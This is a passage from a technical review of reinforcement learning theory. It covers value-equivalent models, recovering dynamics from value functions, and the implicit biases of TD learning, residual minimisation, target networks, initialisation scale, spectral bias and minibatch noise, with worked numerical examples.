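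The paper presents this freedom as an advantage, because a model with too little capacity to describe everything should describe what affects the values. In small tasks, limited-capacity models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was very small.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required only that a model give every policy its correct value function. Many models can meet this condition because it allows errors in irrelevant details, such as the background of an image. Planning with any of them still yields an optimal policy in the real environment.

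This guarantee requires correct values for every policy in every state, which limited data don't supply. When data are scarce, details that seem irrelevant to value on the recorded transitions can still be useful, as the bits are in the two-bit problem. Ignoring them saves capacity but loses constraints the same data could have provided. Whether value equivalence helps therefore depends partly on whether capacity or data is scarcer.

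### Recovering the dynamics from many value functions

Value functions retain more information about the dynamics if an agent learns them for many different goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues proved that the values for enough goals determine the dynamics, and they extracted accurate models of the dynamics from agents that had never explicitly learned one.

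P-learning holds the values, policies and reward functions fixed and adjusts a transition model until the Bellman equation balances, whereas Q-learning holds the environment fixed and adjusts the values. If the values don't fully determine the model, tabular P-learning leaves the undetermined part of its initial guess unchanged.

In a deterministic problem with finitely many states, the action values for a single goal are usually enough to recover the dynamics. The action value Q(s, a) equals r(s′) + γV(s′), which depends only on the next state s′. If this number is different for every state, it identifies s′. In a plain maze it often isn't, because all cells at the same distance from the goal have the same value. But such ties occur only for exceptional reward functions, and adding random noise to the rewards removes them with probability 1. Imperfect action values still identify the next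 state if their errors are small compared with the gaps between the states' numbers.

When transitions are random, the action value gives only the average of these numbers over the possible next states, and many distributions have the same average. The theorem for this case requires at least as many goals as states, with sufficiently varied rewards. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when the possible next states are known, and 2N − 1 are enough when they aren't. Additional policies or discount factors can't generally replace additional goals. With four or more states, there are problems in which a single reward function isn't enough to determine the dynamics, even given the values of every policy at every discount factor.

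Letcher and colleagues tested the finite case in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells in four connected rooms. They trained agents on one or more goals, extracted a model from the values, and used it to plan for two goals the agents had not trained on.

- With deterministic moves and noise added to the rewards, one goal was enough to recover the model exactly.
- With wind that turned half of the moves sideways, four goals led to plans within about 1% of the best possible return. The extraction method was told that each move ends in the current cell or one next to it.
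- With four cells that teleported the agent to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals led to plans within about 0.1% of the best return. The theorem guarantees recovery only with 68.

For these finite problems, they solved for the model by linear programming or direct matching, which was faster than gradient-based P-learning.

Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm with continuous states. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to four positions, then used P-learning to fit a neural network model of the arm's dynamics. The agents' action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Some of this accuracy may come from the model network's starting point, since it initially predicts almost no change, which is a reasonable guess over a short time step. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted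 model came close to the best return on three new goals, including one for the joints' angular velocity, although the original goals specified only positions. The network's starting point can't explain these planning results, because a model in which nothing moves is useless for planning.

Another experiment used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One agent trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The models therefore made mostly the same errors, which must come from something the experiments shared, such as the network architecture, the training method or the extraction.

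Optimal actions alone give less information about the dynamics than numerical values do. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers an observer who knows the optimal actions for every possible reward that depends on the state and action. Many transition models still fit. If all transition probabilities are positive and every state has m actions, the models that fit form a set with 1/m as many dimensions as the set of all models. If the rewards can also depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities in every state where the agent has at least two actions.

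These results make the distinction between model-based and model-free learning less clear. An agent that has learned accurate values for enough goals has the same information about the dynamics as one with a transition model, even if it never predicts a next state. An agent with a model trained only on the values for one reward may have much less.

The gap in Theorem 1.1 depends on ties, where different states have the same value. If no candidate value function has ties, a candidate passes the Bellman test on a deterministic transition only if its own model predicts the recorded next state, so the Bellman-consistent and model-consistent sets are equal. This holds for almost all reward functions, but it requires exact values. A passcode of 20 moves has 1,048,576 possible final records. If their values all lie between 0 and 1, at least two differ by less than a millionth, far less than the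 typical error of a trained value network. Values for several goals can separate such states by larger amounts.

The experiments don't show that the dynamics can be recovered from value functions learned from little data. The FourRooms and Reacher agents each trained for about ten million steps. Across 42 network sizes in Reacher, agents with lower returns also yielded less accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. With few transitions, values for many goals would still have to generalise to states the agent never visited, and how they generalise depends on the network and its training.

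## Which solution gradient updates choose when the value function is linear

With few transitions, a network's values for unvisited states depend on how training moves its weights. For a linear value function, we can calculate these values exactly. Each state s has fixed numerical features φ(s), and its value is their weighted sum, V(s) = φ(s)·w. A neural network has this form if training changes only its last layer and the earlier layers supply the features. The gradient of V(s) with respect to the weights is φ(s), so we know in advance which directions the weights can move in.

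### Regression from zero weights

Ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed, is the simplest case. Suppose a linear model with two weights has to predict 5 from the input (1, 2). Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), and training ends at the only point on that line that fits, which is (1, 2).

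This is also the solution with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector that fits the data). Every other solution is (1, 2) plus a vector perpendicular to it, and so is longer by Pythagoras's theorem.

The argument extends to many examples as long as the weights outnumber them. Every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs, which is the set of all such combinations. Exactly one solution in the span fits the data, and it has the smallest norm of all the solutions that fit. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) describe this result in *Deep learning*, along with the more general result that gradient descent reaches the fitting solution closest to the initial weights. From (0, 5), for example, the model above ends at (−1, 3).

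*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that gradient descent does not change the component of the starting weights that has no effect on predictions for the training data. The squared error does not penalize large weights, so the preference for solutions near the starting weights is an implicit bias of gradient descent.

### One transition, six answers

In value estimation, both the estimate and the target depend on the weights. TD learning ignores the target's dependence. Residual minimisation is full gradient descent on the squared Bellman error, so it adjusts the target as well as the estimate. For a transition from s to s′, a TD update moves the weights along φ(s), and a residual update moves them along φ(s) − γφ(s′).

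In *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2022) proved that the two methods can satisfy every observed Bellman equation and still end at different weights. For example, suppose the data contain a single transition from s to s′, with reward 1 and discount factor 0.9. If s has features (1, 0) and s′ has features (0, 1), then V(s) = w₁ and V(s′) = w₂, so the Bellman equation is w₁ = 1 + 0.9w₂.

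Starting from zero weights, TD learning changes only w₁ and stops at (1, 0). Residual minimisation moves the weights along (1, −0.9), so it ends at c × (1, −0.9). The equation becomes c = 1 − 0.81c, which gives c ≈ 0.55 and weights of about (0.55, −0.50). Residual minimisation therefore satisfies the equation partly by raising V(s) and partly by lowering V(s′), although the data contain no evidence that s′ is bad.

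If the weights start at (0, 5), TD learning leaves w₂ at 5 and raises w₁ to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Residual minimisation again moves the weights along (1, −0.9), until they satisfy the equation at about (3.04, 2.27).

Suppose instead that the features of s′ are (0.5, 0.87), which overlap with those of s. TD learning from zero still changes only w₁, but now V(s′) = 0.5w₁. Learning therefore converges to the solution of w₁ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5w₁, which gives V(s) ≈ 1.82 and V(s′) ≈ 0.91.

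| Features of s′ | Initial weights | Method | V(s) | V(s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | TD learning | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Residual minimisation | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | TD learning | 5.5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | Residual minimisation | 3.04 | 2.27 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) | TD learning | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) | Residual minimisation | 0.60 | −0.44 |

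All six pairs satisfy V(s) = 1 + 0.9V(s′), so the Bellman equation can't rule out any of them. The data contain no transition from s′, so the update rule, the starting weights and the features act as implicit assumptions about its value. With separate features and zero weights, TD learning gives s′ a value of 0, which is correct if the episode ends there. With the overlapping features, it gives s′ half the value of s. If every later step also earns a reward of 1, both states are worth 10 and all six pairs are wrong.

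### The general solutions

For a larger dataset, let each row of the matrix M hold the features of one recorded state. The same row of N holds the average features of the states that followed it, and the same entry of R holds its reward. The Bellman equations for the data are then

Mw = R + γNw.

The problem is overparameterised if there are more weights than distinct recorded states. Xiao and colleagues also assume that no feature vector is a linear combination of the others, so infinitely many weight vectors satisfy all the equations.

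The closed forms use the pseudoinverse M†, the matrix that turns a list of target values into the smallest weights that produce them. Residual minimisation moves along the rows of M − γN. By the regression argument, from zero it reaches the smallest weights that satisfy the Bellman equations:

w = (M − γN)†R.

TD learning moves along the rows of M instead. From zero, its weights are always M†a, where a is the list of current values at the recorded states. The values of the next states are then NM†a. Xiao and colleagues call NM† the core matrix; writing C for it, the Bellman equations become a = R + γCa, and TD learning ends at

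w = M†(I − γC)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

Each row of C contains the weights that best approximate a next state's features as a weighted sum of the recorded states' features. TD learning gives the next state the same weighted sum of the recorded states' values. In the last example of the table, C is the single number 0.5. The equation a = R + γCa has the form of a Bellman equation with C in place of the transition probabilities, although the entries of C can be negative and its rows need not sum to 1. This is another instance of the link Parr and colleagues found between linear value estimation and linear models. The implied model depends on the features as well as the recorded transitions.

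Both solutions can also be described as constrained optimisation. Residual minimisation finds the smallest weights that satisfy the Bellman equations. TD learning finds the smallest that also lie in the span of the recorded states' features. This extra constraint normally leaves only one possible set of weights, so the preference for small weights has no effect and TD weights can be larger than the Bellman equations require. In the first example, their norm is 1, compared with about 0.74 for residual minimisation.

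A small norm is thus a poor guide to which solution generalises better. According to Xiao and colleagues, residual minimisation often generalises worse. They suggest this is because the weights have to predict values, and the features of future states tend to lie closer to the span of the recorded states' features than to the span of the differences M − γN. This is an intuition, not a theorem, and it depends on which states the agent visits later.

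In their bound, the TD solution's error has two main sources. The first is randomness in the recorded transitions, whose effect shrinks as each state appears more often in the data. The second is the part of the best weights outside the span of the recorded features. Repeating the same states doesn't reduce this part, because TD updates never move the weights in those directions.

For other starting weights, let u be the part of the initial weights at right angles to all the recorded features. TD learning never changes u, and if it converges, it ends at

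w = u + M†(I − γC)⁻¹(R + γNu).

The initial values of unvisited states therefore act like extra rewards in the calculation. In the example that starts at (0, 5), the extra reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Fitted value iteration holds the targets fixed, solves the whole regression problem, then recomputes the targets and repeats. Xiao and colleagues analyse a version that takes the smallest-norm solution in every round. When this version converges, it reaches the solution that TD learning reaches from zero weights, whatever its own initial weights. With initial weights (0, 5), the first target is 5.5 and the weights become (5.5, 0). The second target is 1, and the weights settle at (1, 0). But if each regression continues by gradient descent from the current weights, the second weight stays at 5 and the result is (5.5, 5), as with TD learning. Resetting the weights between rounds therefore changes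 the final value of s from 5.5 to 1.

### When the updates converge

Residual minimisation converges for any small enough step size because it is gradient descent on a fixed error function. TD learning and fitted value iteration may not converge. Suppose s has the features (0.5, 0) and s′ has (1, 0), so that C = 2. Every rise in V(s) raises V(s′) by twice as much and the target by 1.8 times as much. Starting from zero with a reward of 1, the values grow without limit under both methods.

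On the same transition, residual minimisation does converge, to V(s) = −1.25 and V(s′) = −2.5. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, but both are negative even though the only recorded reward is positive. Xiao and colleagues also note that for such core matrices a solution can exist but have an arbitrarily large error.

Their convergence condition requires the norm of C, the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector, to be below 1/γ. The condition is more likely to fail when recorded states have similar features, because describing a new state as a mixture of nearly identical states can require large coefficients. In their example with two recorded states, the norm is 1 when the states' features are at right angles and rises to about 2.07 as the features become parallel. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the norm must be below about 1.11, so the condition fails when the features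 are nearly parallel.

Both methods can converge from any starting weights even when the norm is 1/γ or more, so this condition is not the exact boundary that Xiao and colleagues claim, beyond which some starting weights always lead to divergence. Suppose two recorded states both lead to a third, the third leads to an unvisited state, and every state has its own feature. The norm of C is then √2 ≈ 1.41, above the limit of 1.11, but both methods converge from any start because each value depends only on values further along the path. A small norm may also not be enough for TD learning to converge. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) restates the result with a second requirement on the update itself, which also depends on how often each state occurs in the data.

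### Tests in trained networks

If the span constraint causes the difference between TD and residual minimisation, adding it to residual minimisation should remove that difference. Xiao and colleagues do this in the linear case by computing the target's next-state values without the part of the weights outside the span. Residual minimisation then reaches exactly the TD solution, without the risk of divergence.

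For neural networks, they used two penalties. The first discourages last-layer weights outside the span of the current batch's features. The second pushes the features towards right angles with each other, which should keep the core matrix small. They tested both on four simulated control tasks, using fixed datasets collected by random policies: 10,000 transitions each for Acrobot, Cartpole and Reacher, and 1,000 for Pendulum. They used small networks, with layers of 50 or 100 units, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

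On Acrobot and Reacher, residual minimisation matched TD learning when the penalties were used but did worse without them. On Pendulum and Cartpole, the penalties improved TD learning considerably and residual minimisation modestly. Cartpole is an exception to the general pattern because residual minimisation did better than TD learning there without the penalties.

The Reacher result is the clearest support for the theory, because residual minimisation used only the span penalty in that task. On Acrobot it used both penalties, with a much larger coefficient on the feature penalty, so the span constraint may not explain the improvement. Xiao and colleagues tuned the coefficients separately for each task and measured the agents' performance, not the accuracy of their value estimates in unvisited states.

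### Target networks

Deep reinforcement learning systems often stabilise TD learning with a target network, a copy of the value network used to compute the targets. The copy stays fixed for a number of updates, then is reset to the current weights. Resetting it after every update gives ordinary TD learning, and longer intervals bring the method closer to fitted value iteration.

In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) showed that TD learning, fitted value iteration and updates with a target network all solve the same system of equations when the value function is linear. They differ in the preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and mixes the directions of each update. TD learning multiplies every direction by the same step size. Fitted value iteration uses the inverse of the features' covariance matrix when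 that inverse exists, and a target network gives a preconditioner between the two. The preconditioner doesn't change which weights solve the equations, but it can change whether the updates reach them. Either TD learning or fitted value iteration can converge where the other diverges. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly concludes that target networks stabilise the updates without changing the solution they converge to.

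The number of weights also matters for stability. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proved that a target network with a well-tuned refresh interval can guarantee convergence under certain regularity conditions, even for nonlinear value functions and data from another policy. Che and colleagues give a two-state problem in which such conditions fail for some datasets. A single weight w gives the states values w and 2w, and both states lead to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the updates diverge from any nonzero weight if more than a third of the data start in the first state, with or without a target network.

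With enough weights to set the two values independently, a target network makes the updates converge if its refresh interval is long enough. Che and colleagues proved this for any problem in which the data cover every state and action and the updates use the true transition probabilities. Under these conditions, the core matrix is the true transition matrix, and the updates reach the correct values. The starting weights still affect the final weights but no longer affect the value of any state.

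Extra weights alone don't guarantee that TD learning converges. Che and colleagues tested Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 on which TD learning is known to diverge, using more features than states and a discount factor of 0.95. They measured the factor by which the error is eventually multiplied at each step. TD learning diverged with a factor of 1.12, but adding a target network reduced the factor to 0.9962, so it converged. Residual minimisation also converged, but extremely slowly, with a factor of 0.99998.

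With limited data, difficulty arises from next states that have no recorded transition of their own. A complete episode avoids this when evaluating the policy that collected the data, because every next state except the terminal one has its own transition. When the record of an episode is cut short, Che and colleagues add an invented transition from the last state back to itself with no reward. In the one-transition example, this sets V(s′) to 0 and V(s) to 1 from any starting weights. The invented transition is in effect a crude model of what happens after the record ends. It replaces the hidden assumption in the starting weights with an explicit one, which can still be wrong. Che and colleagues count it as a source of error in tasks that continue indefinitely.

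### Double descent

Adding weights also changes how well the solution generalises. In supervised learning, the error on new data often peaks when a model has just enough parameters to fit its training examples, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

In *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in value estimation. Their features came from a hidden layer with fixed random weights. They computed the output weights with LSTD, the direct solution method described earlier, adding a small penalty on the size of those weights. When the penalty is very small, the result is close to the solution TD learning reaches when its weights start at zero. They tested three problems with 356 to 500 states and averaged the results over 30 random draws of the features.

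The largest dataset for Taxi, a simulated taxi in a small grid, had 5,000 transitions and covered 310 of the 356 states. The Bellman error over all states peaked when the number of features was about equal to the number of distinct visited states. By then, the error on the recorded transitions was close to its minimum and showed no peak, so the problem could not be detected from that error. The peak shrank with a stronger penalty on the weights. It also shrank as the data covered more states, and disappeared when the data covered all of them.

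The last result links the peak to unvisited states. A model with barely enough features to fit the data can need very large weights, which produce extreme values at those states. A model with many more features can fit the same data with smaller weights. The peak's location depends on the number of distinct visited states, so thousands of transitions between the same few hundred states don't move it.

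Thomas (2022), in *On the role of overparameterization in off-policy Temporal Difference learning*, found error peaks even when the data covered every state. One peak occurs because some combinations of weights learn much more slowly than others near the threshold, so the error is still high after a limited number of updates. A second peak remains after unlimited training and has no counterpart in supervised learning. It appears just below the threshold, where the features can't represent every value function, and its size depends on the discount factor and the average reward. In a four-room grid with a discount factor of 0.98, this second peak was visible when the average reward was about 0.07 but not when it was about 0.02.

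Brellmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that the discount factor had little effect on their peak. The two results are compatible because Thomas sampled all states equally often, while Brellmann and colleagues sampled states in proportion to how often the policy visits them and left some states out.

Thomas also showed that a step size that works early in training can fail later. As an agent's policy becomes less random, it visits fewer states, so the ratio of weights to visited states rises and the largest stable step size falls. In a four-room grid with 144 state-action pairs and 200 features, stable TD learning with a fixed step size could start to diverge as the policy became greedier.

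### What fixed features leave out

The features determine how much of a recorded state's value carries over to an unvisited one, and they also affect how quickly training reaches a solution. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent moving at random in a two-dimensional grid, with features that respond to nearby positions. The width of these features changed both the speed of learning and the remaining error, and the best width depended on how long training had lasted. With small batches and a constant step size, the error levelled off above zero because each update used only a few randomly sampled episodes, which adds noise that the formulas for the exact solutions leave out.

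Bordelon and colleagues kept the features fixed during training, and the theorems by Xiao, Che and Brellmann and their respective colleagues assume the same. In most deep value networks, training changes the earlier layers too, so M, N and the core matrix change while the weights are still moving towards a solution. In the one-transition example, if training shifted the features of s′ from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.87), the value of s′ in the TD solution from zero would rise from 0 to 0.91 without any new data. To predict the values a full network learns, we therefore also need to know how its features change during training.

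## How initialisation and architecture shape what a network learns

How much a network's features change during training depends mainly on the size of its initial weights and on its width, the number of units in each layer. If the initial weights are large or the network is very wide, the features hardly change, and the formulas for linear value functions still apply. If the initial weights are small, training creates new features that suit the data. The network can then fit the same transitions but assign different values elsewhere.

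### The kernel regime

Suppose a network's value estimate at state s has an error of δ. One small gradient step at s changes the output at another state x by about

step size × δ × K(x, s), where K(x, s) = ∇V(x)·∇V(s).

The neural tangent kernel K(x, s) measures how similar two states x and s are, based on how much the same weight changes affect both outputs. In a linear value function, the gradients with respect to the weights are the features, so K(x, s) = φ(x)·φ(s) and the similarity never changes. In a nonlinear network, the gradients depend on the current weights, so training can make two states more or less similar.

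In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the weights move so little relative to their initial size that the kernel K stays almost constant. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares this regime to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a small push.

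St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, derived a formula for the action values of an infinitely wide network that trains on a sequence of small batches, with targets from a target network. When a batch contains a single state-action pair s, fitting the target at s changes the output at any other pair x by K(x, s)/K(s, s) times the change at s, where K is the neural tangent kernel. If that ratio is 0.5, raising the value at s by 2 raises the value at x by 1. Although the kernel is constant, the order of the batches still affects the result after a limited amount of training, because each batch starts from the values that earlier batches left.

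### The rich regime

In the rich regime the kernel changes during training, so the network learns features. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) calculates the whole transition between the kernel and rich regimes for a simple network. The network's output is a linear function of the input, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares, bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts u and v. Every u and v starts at the same number α, so all the coefficients start at 0 and the initial function is the same for every α.

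Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 2, so any coefficients with b₁ + 2b₂ = 2 fit. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at these solutions:

| Initial scale α | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (limit) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Towards 0 (limit) | 0 | 1 |

The network fits the training example exactly in all five rows, but its prediction for the input (1, 0), which equals b₁, differs between them. The prediction is 0.4 in the large-scale limit and 0 in the small-scale limit. Only the scale of the initial weights can explain this difference, because the class of functions, the data and the initial function are the same in every row.

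The difference arises because each gradient step changes uᵢ in proportion to uᵢ. The weights therefore grow exponentially, and since the second input is twice the first, the exponent for u₂ is twice the exponent for u₁. With α = 0.01, both squares start at 0.0001. By the time u₂² has grown 10,000-fold, to 1, u₁² has grown only 100-fold, to 0.01, so the second coefficient accounts for almost all of the fit. With α = 100, both squares start at 10,000 and need to change by less than 1. Exponential growth is almost linear over such a small relative change, so the coefficients grow in the ratio 1 to 2, as they would in ordinary linear regression.

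At the start of training, the similarity the kernel assigns to two inputs is proportional to their dot product, so (1, 0) somewhat resembles the training example (1, 2). After training from a small α, only the second coordinate contributes noticeably to the similarity, so (1, 0) is treated as almost unrelated to (1, 2).

Woodworth and colleagues proved that when gradient descent fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimises

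Q(b) = Σ α² q(bᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is the minimum-norm solution of linear regression. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log |z|, so a small α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make many coefficients exactly zero. Unlike in linear regression, the solution is not necessarily the one whose weights are closest to the starting weights. The formula for the closest weights gives the same solutions in the limits of large and small α but differs in between.

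The preference for few nonzero coefficients can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If only r of d inputs matter, the small-scale solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well, while the large-scale solution needs on the order of d. The preference is less useful when every input matters. It suits a learner with a dynamics model when the dynamics are factored, because each part of the next state then depends on only a few inputs, while the value may depend on all of them. Woodworth and colleagues did not study this case. Small initial weights also make training slow to start, because gradients are tiny when the weights are near zero.

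The relative sizes of the layers' initial weights matter too. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, replaced each square with a product of two weights, one per layer. They found that the solution depends on the sum of the squares of the two initial weights, not on their product. Initial weights of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product as 0.01 and 1, but in the example above the balanced pair leads to (0.10, 0.95), while the unbalanced pair leads to about (0.38, 0.81), close to the kernel solution.

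### Width and larger networks

Increasing a network's width can bring it into the kernel regime even when its initial outputs are small, because each change in the output is spread over many weights, so none has to move far. Woodworth and colleagues showed this by training a model to fill in a 10 by 10 table from 60 of its entries. Each true entry was the product of a value assigned to its row and a value assigned to its column. The model was a product of two matrices with an adjustable inner width k, and its initial weights had a typical size α. When α²k was far below 1, training recovered the missing entries. When α²k was far above 1, training fitted the 60 known entries but left the others almost at their initial values.

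They saw the same pattern in ordinary networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained networks with 5,000 hidden units from initial weights of different sizes, expressed as multiples of a standard setting. All the networks classified every training image correctly. The error on new images was about 1.4% for multiples up to 2, and about 2.4% for multiples of 50 or more. Training only the output layer on fixed random features gave 2.7%, so the networks with large initial weights gained little from training the hidden layer. In this and their other experiments, the standard setting was close to the edge of the kernel regime.

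Woodworth and colleagues plotted the functions that networks with a single input number learned between the data points. Small initial weights gave straight lines from point to point, while large ones gave smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative sizes of the two layers' weights. If the input were a position along a corridor and the output its value, a network with small initial weights and one with large initial weights could agree at every visited position and differ at all the others.

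Woodworth and colleagues proved their theorems for squared error, the usual loss for value estimates, but the MNIST networks were trained with a classification loss. In classification, the length of training also matters. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, explained that training eventually reaches a rich solution from any initial scale, but found that the loss may first have to fall far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic settings, the solution was unlike either limit.

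### Smooth components first

The kernel also determines which parts of a function a network learns first. We can split the error over the training states into fixed patterns of highs and lows that shrink independently. After training time t with step size η, a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks to e^(−ηλt) of its original size. In ordinary networks, λ falls rapidly as the pattern becomes more jagged. If a smooth pattern has λ = 1 and a jagged one has λ = 0.01, the jagged one takes 100 times as long to learn. This tendency to learn smooth patterns first is called spectral bias.

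Value functions are often jagged even when the environment is simple. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) adapted a problem from Dong and colleagues that has a fractal value function. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions moves the state according to a random piecewise-linear function. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly composes these functions, so the optimal value function had more high-frequency content at longer horizons and higher discount factors.

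Yang and colleagues gave the learner 2,000 transitions, covering both actions in each of 1,000 evenly spaced states, so missing data could not explain a poor fit. After 400 passes through the data, a network with four layers of 400 units had still learned a value function that was far too smooth. The same network also underfitted when trained directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A network with twelve layers did no better. The original network fitted well when trained for 2,000 passes, which shows that it was large enough to represent the value function but needed more updates. Dong and colleagues' result concerns whether a network is large enough, so it does not explain this underfitting.

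To fix this, Yang and colleagues replaced the first layer with Fourier features, which are sines of weighted sums of the inputs. The weights start out random, and a bandwidth setting controls how quickly the sines oscillate. A higher bandwidth gives jagged patterns larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. On the small problem, the new network fitted the value function after 400 passes.

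Yang and colleagues then tested Fourier features in both the value network and the policy network on eight simulated control tasks. The features improved performance on the more complex tasks and made little difference on the simpler ones. On a task with a running four-legged robot, networks with Fourier features matched ordinary ones with a sixth as many updates. Without a target network, the ordinary networks failed on every task, while those with Fourier features lost little performance on seven of the eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this stability to a more local kernel, which means that an update at one state has less effect on the values of neighbouring states and therefore on the update's own target.

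A more local kernel also generalises less to unvisited states. In *Frequency and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), networks with high-frequency Fourier features fitted the mountain-car value function more precisely than ordinary networks on the training states but failed to generalise to held-out regions. Yang and colleagues used a small problem with data everywhere, so their results could show the benefit of high frequencies but not this failure to generalise. When data are scarce, the best bandwidth depends on how smooth the true value function is between the recorded states.

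Bootstrapping has the opposite bias and corrects smooth errors most slowly. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, examines a table of values for a fixed policy. If the table is trained on complete returns, all components of the error shrink at the same rate. With TD learning, each component shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is now the component's eigenvalue under the environment's transitions. Smooth patterns have λ close to 1. With γ = 0.9, an error that is equal at every state (λ = 1) shrinks at a tenth of the rate of a pattern with λ = 0.

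*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tension between neural networks, which tend to generalise first and memorise later, and tabular TD learning, which learns the overall structure of the value function only late in training. A value network trained by TD learning is subject to both effects, so the order in which it learns the components of the value function depends on the environment's transitions as well as on the architecture.

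### Minibatch noise

In linear regression, training on small random batches leads to the same solution as training on the full dataset, but in the network with squared weights it leads to a different one.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled stochastic gradient descent on this network as a continuous process with random noise. They proved that, with high probability, the process converges to a solution that minimises the same penalty Q but with a smaller α. The reduction depends on the step size and the training loss accumulated over the run, so slower convergence reduces α more. In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 inputs, stochastic gradient descent generalised better than full-batch training from the same initial weights because the correct solution was sparse, with only five inputs that mattered.

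Step size also matters. According to *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), earlier work on sparse regression found that large steps can improve stochastic gradient descent but harm the full-batch version. In neural networks more generally, noise is usually thought to steer training towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights hardly raise the loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which this preference grows stronger as batches get smaller.

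The theorem by Pesme and colleagues doesn't cover TD learning in a random environment. In their model, the noise fades as the network fits the data, because the final solution fits every example exactly. Sampled TD targets keep varying even when the values are correct, so the noise persists.

### Preferences and constraints

Initial scale, spectral bias and minibatch noise create soft preferences, which further data can override. If the example with two coefficients also included the input (1, 0) with target 0.4, only the coefficients (0.4, 0.8) would fit, so training that fitted both examples would end there from any initial scale. Architecture can also create a soft preference, since networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. But it can impose a hard constraint too, which removes hypotheses before the learner sees any data.

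Symmetry is a common example. Take the grid with three rows and three columns again, but put the goal in the centre, so that a quarter turn leaves the problem unchanged. Suppose the turn also leaves the policy unchanged, and each of the eight cells around the goal can have one of ten values. Without a constraint, there are 100 million (10⁸) candidate value functions. A network built to give the same output for every rotation of its input must assign the same value to all four corners and a single value to the four cells beside the goal, which leaves 100 (10²) candidates.

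One recorded walk from a corner to the next cell and then to the goal determines two values, −1.9 and −1. With the symmetry constraint, these determine the entire value function; otherwise, six cells are undetermined and a million candidate functions still fit the data. An ordinary network might give the other corners the same value, but neither its architecture nor the data would require this.

A wrong constraint causes errors that more data can't correct. Suppose leaving one of the corners gives 1 less reward, so its true value is −2.9. The symmetric network can't represent this difference. If it is fitted by squared error to equal numbers of returns from each corner, it assigns all four corners the average, −2.15, however many returns it receives. Hypothesis elimination carries the same risk when the class leaves out the true model.

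### How much carries over to TD learning

Most of the theory above assumes that training follows the gradient of a fixed loss, but TD learning does not. For example, if V(s) = w₁, V(s′) = w₂, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a transition from s to s′ changes w₁ in proportion to 1 + 0.9w₂ − w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. The update to w₁ therefore depends on w₂, but the update to w₂ does not depend on w₁. If the updates were the gradient of a smooth function, each would change with the other weight at the same rate, so no loss function has these updates as its gradient.

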